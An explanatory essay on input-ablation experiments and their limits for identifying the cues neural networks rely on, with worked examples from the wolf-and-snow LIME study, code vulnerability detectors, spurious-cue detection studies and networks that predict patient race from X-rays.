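# What removing parts of an input can and cannot show about the features a neural network uses

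## What is an input-ablation experiment?

An input-ablation experiment tests which properties of its input a neural network depends on. The experimenter removes or alters one property of a working network's input and measures how much the output changes. The term "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means removing tissue. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind these experiments to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which we compare two cases that differ in one circumstance and attribute any difference in the result to that circumstance. They count 26 published methods that explain machine-learning models by removing something.

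The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he had learned to read faint facial expressions in the person questioning him, and he could not answer when he could not see the person's face. Neural networks have behaved similarly. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs, have a watermark in the lower left corner. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that one classifier recognised horses by that watermark and failed to recognise them without it.

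### Classifiers, units and cues

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("wolf", "husky", "teapot"). It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, and its scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. A neural network classifier computes these scores through layers of small elements called units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer below. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the scores match the labels on a large set of examples. In many image experiments, that set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody specifies which properties of a photograph should determine the scores, so researchers have to find out after training which ones do.

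A cue is any property of the input that the network might use, such as the texture of fur, snow in the background, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, or an applicant's name. Reliance is the degree to which the output depends on a cue over a stated set of inputs. The set matters because a network could rely heavily on snow in photographs of wolves and not at all in photographs of teapots.

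### The four steps

In an input-ablation experiment, the experimenter chooses a cue, removes or alters it in the input, and compares the network's outputs on the two versions. The experimenter then infers how much the network relies on the cue from how much the output changes.

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, went through these steps with networks that scan computer code for security flaws. They suspected that the networks were relying on variable names, which have no bearing on whether a program is safe, so they renamed the variables with a tool that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. In one example, CodeBERT, a network trained on source code, gave a short function with a memory leak a 0.9493 probability of being vulnerable. When they renamed "s", "nbits" and "inverse" to "out1", "dst0" and "out0", the probability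 fell to 0.2270 and the network classified the function as safe. The leak was still there and only the names had changed, so the names must account for the drop.

The experiment can only test cues that someone has named in advance. Removing a cue also means replacing it with something else, because a network built for a full grid of pixels cannot accept a grid with a hole in it. Covert and colleagues list the replacements researchers have used: zeros, a default value such as grey, a blurred copy of the original, a patch painted in by a generative model, or an average over values from other examples. Any of these may disturb more than the cue or leave some of it behind.

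### Measuring the change

Write f(x) for the network's score on input x, and f(x without c) for its score once the experimenter has removed cue c. The score change for one input is

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ without } c)$$

and the usual summary is its average over a set of inputs. Here is a small example with invented numbers. A classifier returns a probability of "wolf", and anything above 0.5 counts as the answer "wolf". The experimenter takes four photographs of wolves on snow and replaces the snow with grass.

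| Wolf photograph (invented data) | Score on snow | Score on grass | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The average score change is 0.375. The other common measure is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the edited inputs divided by accuracy on the originals. The classifier gets four out of four right on snow and two out of four on grass, so it retains 50% of its accuracy. Photograph B's score fell by 0.30, but the classifier still labels it a wolf, so the drop does not affect retained accuracy. If snow raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others, the changes cancel, and the average can be near zero even when snow has a large effect on every photograph.

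f need not be the score of one class, either. Covert and colleagues treat the choice of output as a separate decision. An experimenter who tracks a class score learns whether the cue pushes that score up or down, while one who tracks the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) learns whether the cue makes the prediction more correct.

Dividing by the original accuracy helps when the subjects start from different levels, as people and networks do. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used retained accuracy to compare twenty human participants with several image networks. They cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles to destroy shape, and they smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after a three-by-three shuffle. It kept only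 28% after a six-by-six shuffle, which breaks up the shapes of parts as well as the overall outline, while the human participants kept 76%. If the smoothing removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffling removed shape, the network relied on local shape far more than on texture for these pictures.

### Removal and insertion

Removing a cue from a set of inputs tests whether the network needs it on those inputs. We can test whether a cue is enough to change the output in a particular context by adding it there, but neither result implies the other.

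Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" whenever a picture contains snow or a wolf's face. Removing the snow from a photograph of a wolf doesn't change the answer, because the face is still there, but adding snow to a photograph of a husky changes the answer to "wolf". If the classifier instead answers "wolf" only when a picture contains both, removing the snow from the wolf photograph changes the answer, and adding snow to the husky photograph doesn't.

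Covert and colleagues write the two tests side by side. Let u(S) be the output when only the cues in the set S are present, and let D be the set of all of them. Then for a cue i,

$$\text{removal} = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{insertion} = u(\{i\}) - u(\{\})$$

Insertion here means adding the cue to an otherwise empty input, such as snow with no animal. Adding snow under a husky falls between the two formulas because the rest of the picture stays. Each formula makes only one comparison, so neither shows how cues interact. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for these interactions by averaging the cue's contribution over every combination of the other cues. There are 2^d combinations of d cues, or over a million for twenty cues, so in practice researchers estimate the value from a sample.

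The code-scanning networks show how much the choice can matter. Rahman and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of flaws found. On one dataset, Big-Vul, CodeBERT scored 0.36. Random new variable names lowered the score only to 0.32, and on a second dataset they made no difference. When the researchers gave safe functions the names most common in vulnerable ones, and the reverse, the score on Big-Vul fell to 0.21. That edit both removes the old names and inserts misleading ones. Another test left the existing code alone and added a block that never runs, full of calls typical of the opposite class. The score fell to 0.10, against 0.35 for a random block. Names and calls from the wrong class were therefore enough to mislead CodeBERT, even though it hardly needed the original names and a test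 that only randomized them would have shown almost no reliance.

### Editing the input or retraining the network

The experiments described so far keep the network fixed. Some experiments also edit the training data, train a new network on it, and measure the new network's performance. Their results look similar, but they don't show which features the original network uses.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, remove-and-retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They designed it to grade methods that rank pixels by importance. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch, and measured how far accuracy fell. As a control, they also replaced pixels at random. With 90% of pixels replaced this way, the accuracy of a ResNet-50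 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%.

The 63.53% reflects how much information remains in the pictures. A random tenth of the pixels still carries most of what a network needs to classify them, provided it has been trained on pictures in that state. The 0.5% is a measure of the original network, but it is hard to interpret because some of the drop may come from how strange the pictures had become rather than from the information they had lost. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, since the network being tested is no longer the one they set out to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), a later paper on explaining image classifiers, makes the same distinction, with test-time removal measuring the particular network and retraining giving more information about the key features of the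 dataset.

In the wolf example, a new classifier trained on photographs without snow may well learn muzzles and ears and score as highly as the original. This would show that the task can be done without snow, but the original classifier could still have relied on snow alone. A retrained network can even learn cues that the edit itself created. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are themselves information. Editing the input at test time is therefore the relevant experiment for finding out what a given network uses, even if the results are hard to interpret.

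### The main forms

Occlusion is the simplest version for images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Those probabilities, plotted over the picture, form a heat map of the regions that matter. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the top answer became "tennis ball". The experimenter chooses the size of the square but not which cue to remove, so someone still has to look at the heat map and decide what under the square mattered.

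In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remove many pieces of an input at once. Their method, LIME, divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out in each, and runs the network on every copy. For each copy, a row of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches were left visible. LIME then fits a linear formula, g(z′) = w · z′, to the network's scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The fitted weights w are the explanation, and a large positive weight means that the patch pushed the score up. The formula holds only in the neighbourhood of that picture. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

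In their paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a real version of the wolf example. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was a fair test of whether explanations help people, but an easy one for LIME, because snow fills whole patches of an image.

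In text, an experimenter can edit a named concept directly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this for language models that make accept-or-reject decisions. For each concept, it uses one instruction to make the concept more prominent in the input and another to remove it, producing pairs of inputs that ideally differ only in that concept. McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired outcomes, then checks whether the decisions that flip within pairs lean in one direction more than chance would explain.

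In a cue-conflict experiment, two cues in the same image indicate different classes. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an image-blending technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair, and checked which class the network predicted. This measures preference between the two cues, not reliance on either. Burgert and colleagues object that a network may classify by one cue because it is more salient in the blended image, and may still depend on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

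In all these forms, the experimenter intervenes on the input. If a classifier gives high wolf scores to snowy photographs, that is weak evidence that it uses the snow, because snowy photographs differ from others in many other ways. Changing the snow while keeping the wolf gives much better evidence. The experimenter only needs to be able to submit inputs and read outputs, not see inside the network. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys over 300 works, most of them on methods that do require access to the network's internals, such as recording which inputs excite a unit or switching the unit off to see what the network can no longer do. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, treating every model as a black box, so the same procedure works on a neural network or a model with no units.

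## Why must the experimenter guess the cues first?

An experimenter who works only with inputs and outputs must choose which inputs to submit. To replace snow with grass, someone has to think of snow, then specify which pixels to change and what to put in their place. Nobody can specify such an edit for "whatever the network is using." An ablation study therefore compares only the cues that the experimenter thought of and chose to test. If removing the snow lowers the average wolf score by 0.375 and removing the animals' collars lowers it by 0.02, the network relies more on snow than on collars. But if the images also contain a watermark that nobody noticed, the study doesn't measure its effect, and the results may look the same whether or not the network depends on it.

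When Rahman and colleagues tested the code-scanning networks, they first suspected variable names and the names of API calls (calls to ready-made functions), and then designed an edit for each. Their results can't show whether the networks use a function's length or indentation, because neither was on the list. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends a similar order of work for AI in surgery. It advises developers to use clinical expertise and predefined checklists to flag variables that may accompany the outcome without plausibly causing it, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly for certain procedures, and then to alter those variables and see whether the predictions change. Expertise should improve the list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

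Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a cue the experimenter failed to guess either. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. A network that relies on one of them keeps scoring well until it is given data in which the correlation has changed.

### Null results and positive results

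Suppose the experimenter replaces the snow with grass and the wolf scores don't change. This rules out reliance on snow only for this edit and these photographs. The network might still rely on snow when the wolf is small or has turned its head away, and a different edit might reveal reliance that this one missed.

The code-scanning networks show how easily an experimenter can miss a cue that a network uses. On the Devign dataset, CodeBERT's F1 score was 0.61, and random new variable names made no difference. Rahman and colleagues then drew the new names from the 100 that were most common in the opposite class, and the score was still 0.61. It fell to 0.55 when they narrowed the pool to the 50 most common names, and to 0.52 with the five most common. An experimenter who had stopped at 100 names would have had two null results for a cue that the network does use. The null result with 100 names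 also didn't carry over to UniXcoder, a similar network, whose score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 with the same pool.

If the wolf scores do fall, then something that the edit changed matters to the network. "Snow" is one description of it. But grass is also darker than snow, and greener, and rougher, so the network may be using whiteness, or a bright lower half of the picture, or it may be reacting to the grass. To choose between these descriptions, the experimenter has to find pictures for which they predict different scores. Here is an invented set of such pictures, with the wolf score that each description predicts:

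| If the classifier uses | Wolf on white sand | Wolf on snow at dusk | Wolf on dark soil, snowy trees above |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | low | high | high |
| whiteness anywhere | high | low | high |
| a bright lower half | high | low | low |

These rival explanations are realistic. The bad classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on purpose answered "wolf" for snow or any light background at the bottom of the image, so it would have been wrong to call it a snow detector. Each column of the table is also a guess, because someone had to think of testing white sand. An experimenter who never considers brightness will see the scores fall on grass, conclude that the classifier detects snow, and be surprised when it labels a husky on a beach as a wolf.

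A positive result can be useful even when its description is wrong. If the classifier's scores collapse on grass, it is unsuitable for counting wolves in summer, whatever caused the collapse.

### How the list grows

Testing cues one at a time is cheap, but a network can use cues in combination. The classifier from the previous section that needs either snow or a wolf's face passes a removal test of each cue alone. To catch such cases, the experimenter has to remove cues together, and the number of experiments grows quickly. For a list of 20 cues, the numbers of single ablations, of pairs, and of subsets of any size (including the empty one) are

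$$\binom{20}{1} = 20, \qquad \binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190, \qquad 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

At one second per experiment, the single ablations take 20 seconds, the pairs take about three minutes and the full set of combinations takes twelve days. With 30 cues, the full set takes 34 years. These times assume one edit per cue. If the experimenter tries three replacements for each of the 20 cues, each cue has four possible states, and testing all 4^20 versions would take about 35,000 years.

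We can't always predict the effect of combined edits from the effect of each edit alone. Rahman and colleagues also combined their two edits, and in most cases the networks did worse than under either edit alone. GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, was an exception on Devign. Its F1 score was 0.62 on the original code, 0.47 with misleading API calls and 0.59 with variable names from the opposite class's top 50. If the two losses added up, the score with both edits would have been 0.44, but it was 0.60, almost the same as on the original code.

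Researchers can test a sample of the subsets instead of all of them, as they do to estimate Shapley values. Sampling reduces the number of experiments but adds no cues to the list. Even running all 1,048,576 experiments would not test a twenty-first cue. Researchers also cannot avoid the list by trying every possible input, because a greyscale patch of ten by ten pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, already has more than 10^240 versions.

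### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion and LIME seem to be counterexamples to the claim that the experimenter must guess the cues first. Zeiler and Fergus didn't have to suspect that the Pomeranian's face mattered before they moved a grey square across the image, and nobody had to name snow as a possible cue before running LIME.

The best case for this objection comes from text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Nobody had to list "Posting" beforehand. LIME removed words at random to find the ones that affected the prediction, and a reader could see at once that these had nothing to do with either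 subject.

LIME can find a cue that is a single word because it cuts text into words. The method's designer chooses these pieces before seeing the network, and that choice is a guess about the form a cue will take. LIME's explanations for text record only which words are present, so they can't describe a classifier that depends on word order. For images, the pieces are patches in LIME and squares in occlusion. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the presence or absence of patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since greying out any one patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia. The same goes for other cues that cover the whole picture, such as a slight blur or the grain of a particular camera.

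Even when the cue fits inside a patch, the output is still a location. If LIME highlights the strip of ground under the wolf, the cue could again be snow, whiteness or a bright lower half, and a person has to choose between them. This step was trivial with "Posting" because a word needs no separate label.

Newer methods reduce some of the labour. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a shortcut may sit in a different place in every picture, which makes it hard to notice when looking at one heat map at a time. The method combines heat maps with segmentation maps, which divide each picture into regions, and summarises them over many pictures. In tests on two image datasets, it detected shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures. This helps with rare cues, but it depends on the segmentation giving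 the cue its own region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that most analyses of heat maps also assume that people can see the cue, an assumption that fails for whatever lets networks recognise a patient's race in medical images.

### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty with living cells. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) reviews work by Tanaka's group on area TE, a part of the temporal cortex that monkeys need for recognising objects. To find out which visual feature makes a given cell in this area fire, the group removed parts of the visual input.

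The experimenters first recorded from a single cell while presenting many three-dimensional models of animals and plants. They filmed the objects that excited the cell and picked the most effective image. Then they simplified this image step by step, checking the cell's response each time, until they had the smallest combination of features that still produced the maximal response, which they called the critical feature. For one cell, the starting image was a water bottle and the critical feature was a vertical ellipse with a projection pointing downward.

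Another cell responded best to a model of a pear. Its critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded head sticking out at ten o'clock, joined by a smooth concave neck. Neither the head nor the body produced any response alone. Replacing the round head with a square abolished the response, cutting the body in half reduced it by 51%, and giving the neck sharp corners or straight sides reduced it by 78% or 85%. An experimenter who showed this cell heads and bodies separately would have concluded that neither part affected its response.

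The procedure is careful, but it starts from whichever object in the experimenter's collection excites the cell most. If the cell would have fired twice as hard for something outside the collection, the simplification never finds it. Experimenters also test only the simplifications they think of. And the procedure shows what excites one cell, not what the animal's decision depends on.

Gross and his colleagues had earlier tried to do without a collection of objects by using simple waves around a circle as test shapes. These waves form a complete set, because any outline can be built by adding them up. Some cells did respond to waves of a particular frequency, but the group later found that a cell's response to a compound outline was far from the sum of its responses to the component waves. A complete set of test shapes removes the need to guess the cues only if the system responds to a whole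 as the sum of its parts.

More recent neuroscience has mostly made the collection larger. *XDream*, a paper on finding the images that visual neurons prefer, warns that experiments with hand-chosen images could be missing what the neurons respond to. Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, cut 560,000 fragments out of 7,753 photographs and looked for the fragment whose similarity to each of 104 test images best predicted the responses at a recording site in a monkey's temporal cortex. The best fragments explained 45% of the variation in the responses on average. The researchers didn't have to name a feature in advance, and they tested far more candidates than any person would think of, but they were still searching a fixed list, and the best fragments on it left over half of the variation unexplained. *Neuronal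 tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* suggests that features are hard to name because a single neuron may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and what they share is difficult to define beforehand.

### Knowing and not knowing the cue

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters in practice whether the person examining a network already suspects the right cue. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has not been told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

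The researchers planted cues so that they would know the right answer in advance, much as others plant trojans (hidden triggers) in networks. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. In one version, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag "MGH".

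They then checked that the networks had learned the planted cue. Write ŷ(x) for the class that the network chooses for image x, and let j be the class that had the cue c in training. Their spurious score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Adebayo and colleagues took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not put in class j, added the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to j. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays turns 90 of them into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the planted cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. This insertion test worked for the tag, the stripes and even the faint blur. They could run it because they had planted the cues themselves.

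The engineer can't, so she would turn to explanation tools. The study tested three kinds, none of them an input ablation. Feature attribution produces a heat map from the network's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, needs example images of a concept, such as X-rays with tags. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these examples from other images, then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the network's answer for a given test image.

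For attribution, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that marks only the planted cue. They treat a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for four attribution methods on the hand X-rays:

| Planted cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
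| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map even matched the tag better for a network that ignored it (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). So a bright spot over a tag is poor evidence that the network relies on the tag, even for someone checking for that reliance. The blur hardly showed up in the maps.

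The engineer may also have no tagged X-rays to look at. For this case the researchers compared the heat maps of spurious and normal networks on X-rays without the tag, and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their measurements only partly support this. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so those maps did differ. But she has no normal network to compare hers with, and a heat map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag.

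TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of normal and spurious networks. All six were reasonable candidates, but the researchers could not tell from the scores that a cue was missing from the list.

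ACE tries to build TCAV's list of concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and using the segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms on their images. The algorithms separated the tag into its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and they were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point ranking could also reveal a planted cue, because a spurious network ranked more images with that cue near the top. But the user has to choose a test image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. The quality of these rankings is often checked by measuring how many top-ranked images come from the test image's own class. This measure improved when the network was spurious, so it would have made someone who didn't know about the cue more confident.

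The researchers then ran a study with 200 people. They randomly assigned participants to a group that they told about possible spurious signals or to a group that they didn't tell. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of one of the tools, or with the predictions alone, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). These are the median ratings:

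| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who didn't know the cue, every tool lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. The explanations made these people more hesitant, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that no tool was effective for them is slightly too strong. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to make anyone stop a deployment. With training-point ranking, the normal network also got a 3. The only group whose median fell below the middle knew about possible spurious signals and also had TCAV, the tool that tests a named concept. Telling people about possible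 spurious signals without giving them a tool did not change their rating of the spurious network.

Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field, so specialists might do better. The wolf study by Ribeiro and colleagues offers only limited support for this. Nearly all the graduate students mentioned snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but many had also mentioned it before seeing them, and snow is an unusually easy cue to recognise in a highlighted patch.

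### Newer evidence

*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective* dates from 2022, and the tools have changed since then, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) report a more hopeful result for audio in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They built a system that proposes names for cues without a list of candidates.

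They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds, using recordings in which each sound always occurred with a second one: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. Four classifiers learned the second sound as a shortcut. The liquid classifier, for example, had a recall of 0.847 (averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips) when the liquid clips contained female speech and 0.579 when they didn't. The dog classifier did equally well with and without clocks, so it served as a control.

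The system cuts each recording into 100-millisecond pieces, silences or masks different pieces, and estimates which ones affect the classifier's output most. It keeps the top tenth and passes the result to six AI models that describe sounds in words. A language model then searches for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it. The surviving concepts for the applause, car and liquid classifiers included "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking", while those for the dog classifier did not include a clock.

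This is a partial answer to Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody gave the system the names of the planted sounds. But the conditions were favourable. Every shortcut was an audible event with an ordinary name, and most of them start and stop, so cutting the recording into short pieces can isolate them. A faint hum through the whole recording would pose the same problem for the system as sepia does for LIME. The system also returned concepts that were not shortcuts. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, it returned "Beep", which came from music that the masking had cut off, and "Explosion", which was the applause itself. Somebody has to separate such concepts from the real shortcuts, and Bolaños and colleagues already knew which sounds they had planted. For the bird classifier, whose shortcut was wind, the system returned only "Continuous Sound", and a person would have to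 listen to the recordings to identify the sound as wind.

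## What if the real cue is one that nobody would name?

The cues in the experiments so far, such as snow, hospital tags and laughter, have ordinary names. An experimenter might not think of one, but would understand it once someone pointed it out. A network can also use patterns that nobody has a word for, or that people can't see. Even an expert with plenty of time would struggle to put such a cue on the candidate list.

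A well-known example is *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict a patient's race from X-rays and scans. They used the race that patients reported for themselves, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. Their three main collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University's hospitals, hold about 680,000 chest X-rays.

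They measured success by the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Let s(x) be the score for "Black" that the network gives to image x. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the other groups:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{Black}}) > s(x_{\text{other}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two Black patients score 0.9 and 0.6, and two other patients score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a Black patient with one of the others, and the Black patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

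On X-rays the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. They also worked on images from hospitals they had not been trained on. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC for identifying Black patients of 0.96 on CheXpert and 0.98 on the Emory images. Other networks reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues note that an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, and suggest that the way those networks were pre-trained may explain the gap.

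Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such images. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, they do no better than chance. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also finds that a general-purpose chest X-ray model captures significantly more information about race than board-certified radiologists do. So Gichoya and colleagues had no expert who could tell them which cue to test, and they had to work from differences between patients that the medical literature already described.

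### Testing the known differences between patients

They first tested how well a simple statistical model could predict a patient's race from a single recorded fact, such as body-mass index, without using any images.

| Recorded facts used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
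| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

These results put a rough ceiling on what each fact could explain, although they are not ablations, because nobody altered a network's input. If a network's score depended only on the recorded body-mass index, its AUC could not be much above 0.55, so body-mass index can't be the whole explanation for an AUC of 0.98. It could still be part of the explanation. The combined facts give an AUC of 0.65, which is well above chance, and an X-ray contains more than the record does. Two patients with the same body-mass index can carry their weight in different places, and a network might pick up that difference.

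The researchers also held the suspected factor roughly constant. They divided the Emory patients into four groups by body-mass index and tested an already trained network within each group. Its AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, so it didn't need large differences in body-mass index to make its predictions. To control for disease, they used only X-rays labelled "no finding" and still got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. This rules out the labelled diseases as a necessary cue, but not illnesses that nobody labelled. The National Cancer Institute summary still lists disease severity and general health as possible explanations.

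A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data in which diseases were equally distributed across groups had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The drop may be due to a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but disease may also account for some of it.

Comparing age groups also indirectly tests whether the network was detecting the accumulated effects of stress and poor living conditions on health. If it was, race should be easier to predict in older patients. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives the AUCs for Black patients in five age groups. They range from 0.91 to 0.95 and don't rise with age.

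### Removing parts of the X-ray

The team then altered the X-rays. In some tests they gave the altered images to an already trained network to measure what it relied on. In others they trained a new network on the altered images. The table combines figures from both versions of the study. On unaltered images the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the network and the test.

| What the researchers removed or altered | Network tested | AUC |
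|---|---|---|
| Brightness above 60%, to remove bone density | Retrained | 0.96 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.95 (CheXpert) |
| Any one of nine patches | Retrained | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Eight of the nine patches | Retrained | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Everything except a narrow band of fine detail | Retrained | 0.84 |
| Resolution, down to 4 × 4 pixels | Retrained | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Regions that a heat map marked as important | Finished | 0.67 or more |
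| The lungs | Finished | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs | Finished | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clarity, by adding noise | Finished | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Clarity, by blurring | Finished | 0.64 to 0.72 |

The bone test started from evidence that Black patients have higher average bone mineral density than White patients. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and trained new networks on the result. Those networks did nearly as well as before, so a network doesn't need the brightest values to predict race. The new networks could still have used bone, because capping removes differences between bright pixels but can leave the outline of a rib intact. Gichoya and colleagues say they couldn't check how much bone tissue remained visible.

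The researchers used the nine-patch tests to look for local cues, such as the markers that technicians place in a corner of the image. They divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid, blacked out one patch and trained a new network. The AUC hardly changed whichever patch they removed, so no single patch contains information that a network must have. But several patches could carry the same information, and removing them one at a time would not reveal it. When they trained networks on a single patch, the three patches in the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 and the middle patch of the bottom row gave 0.60. Gichoya and colleagues describe the performance from one patch as almost identical to that from the whole image in most cases, which is accurate for the top row but overstates the results for the other patches.

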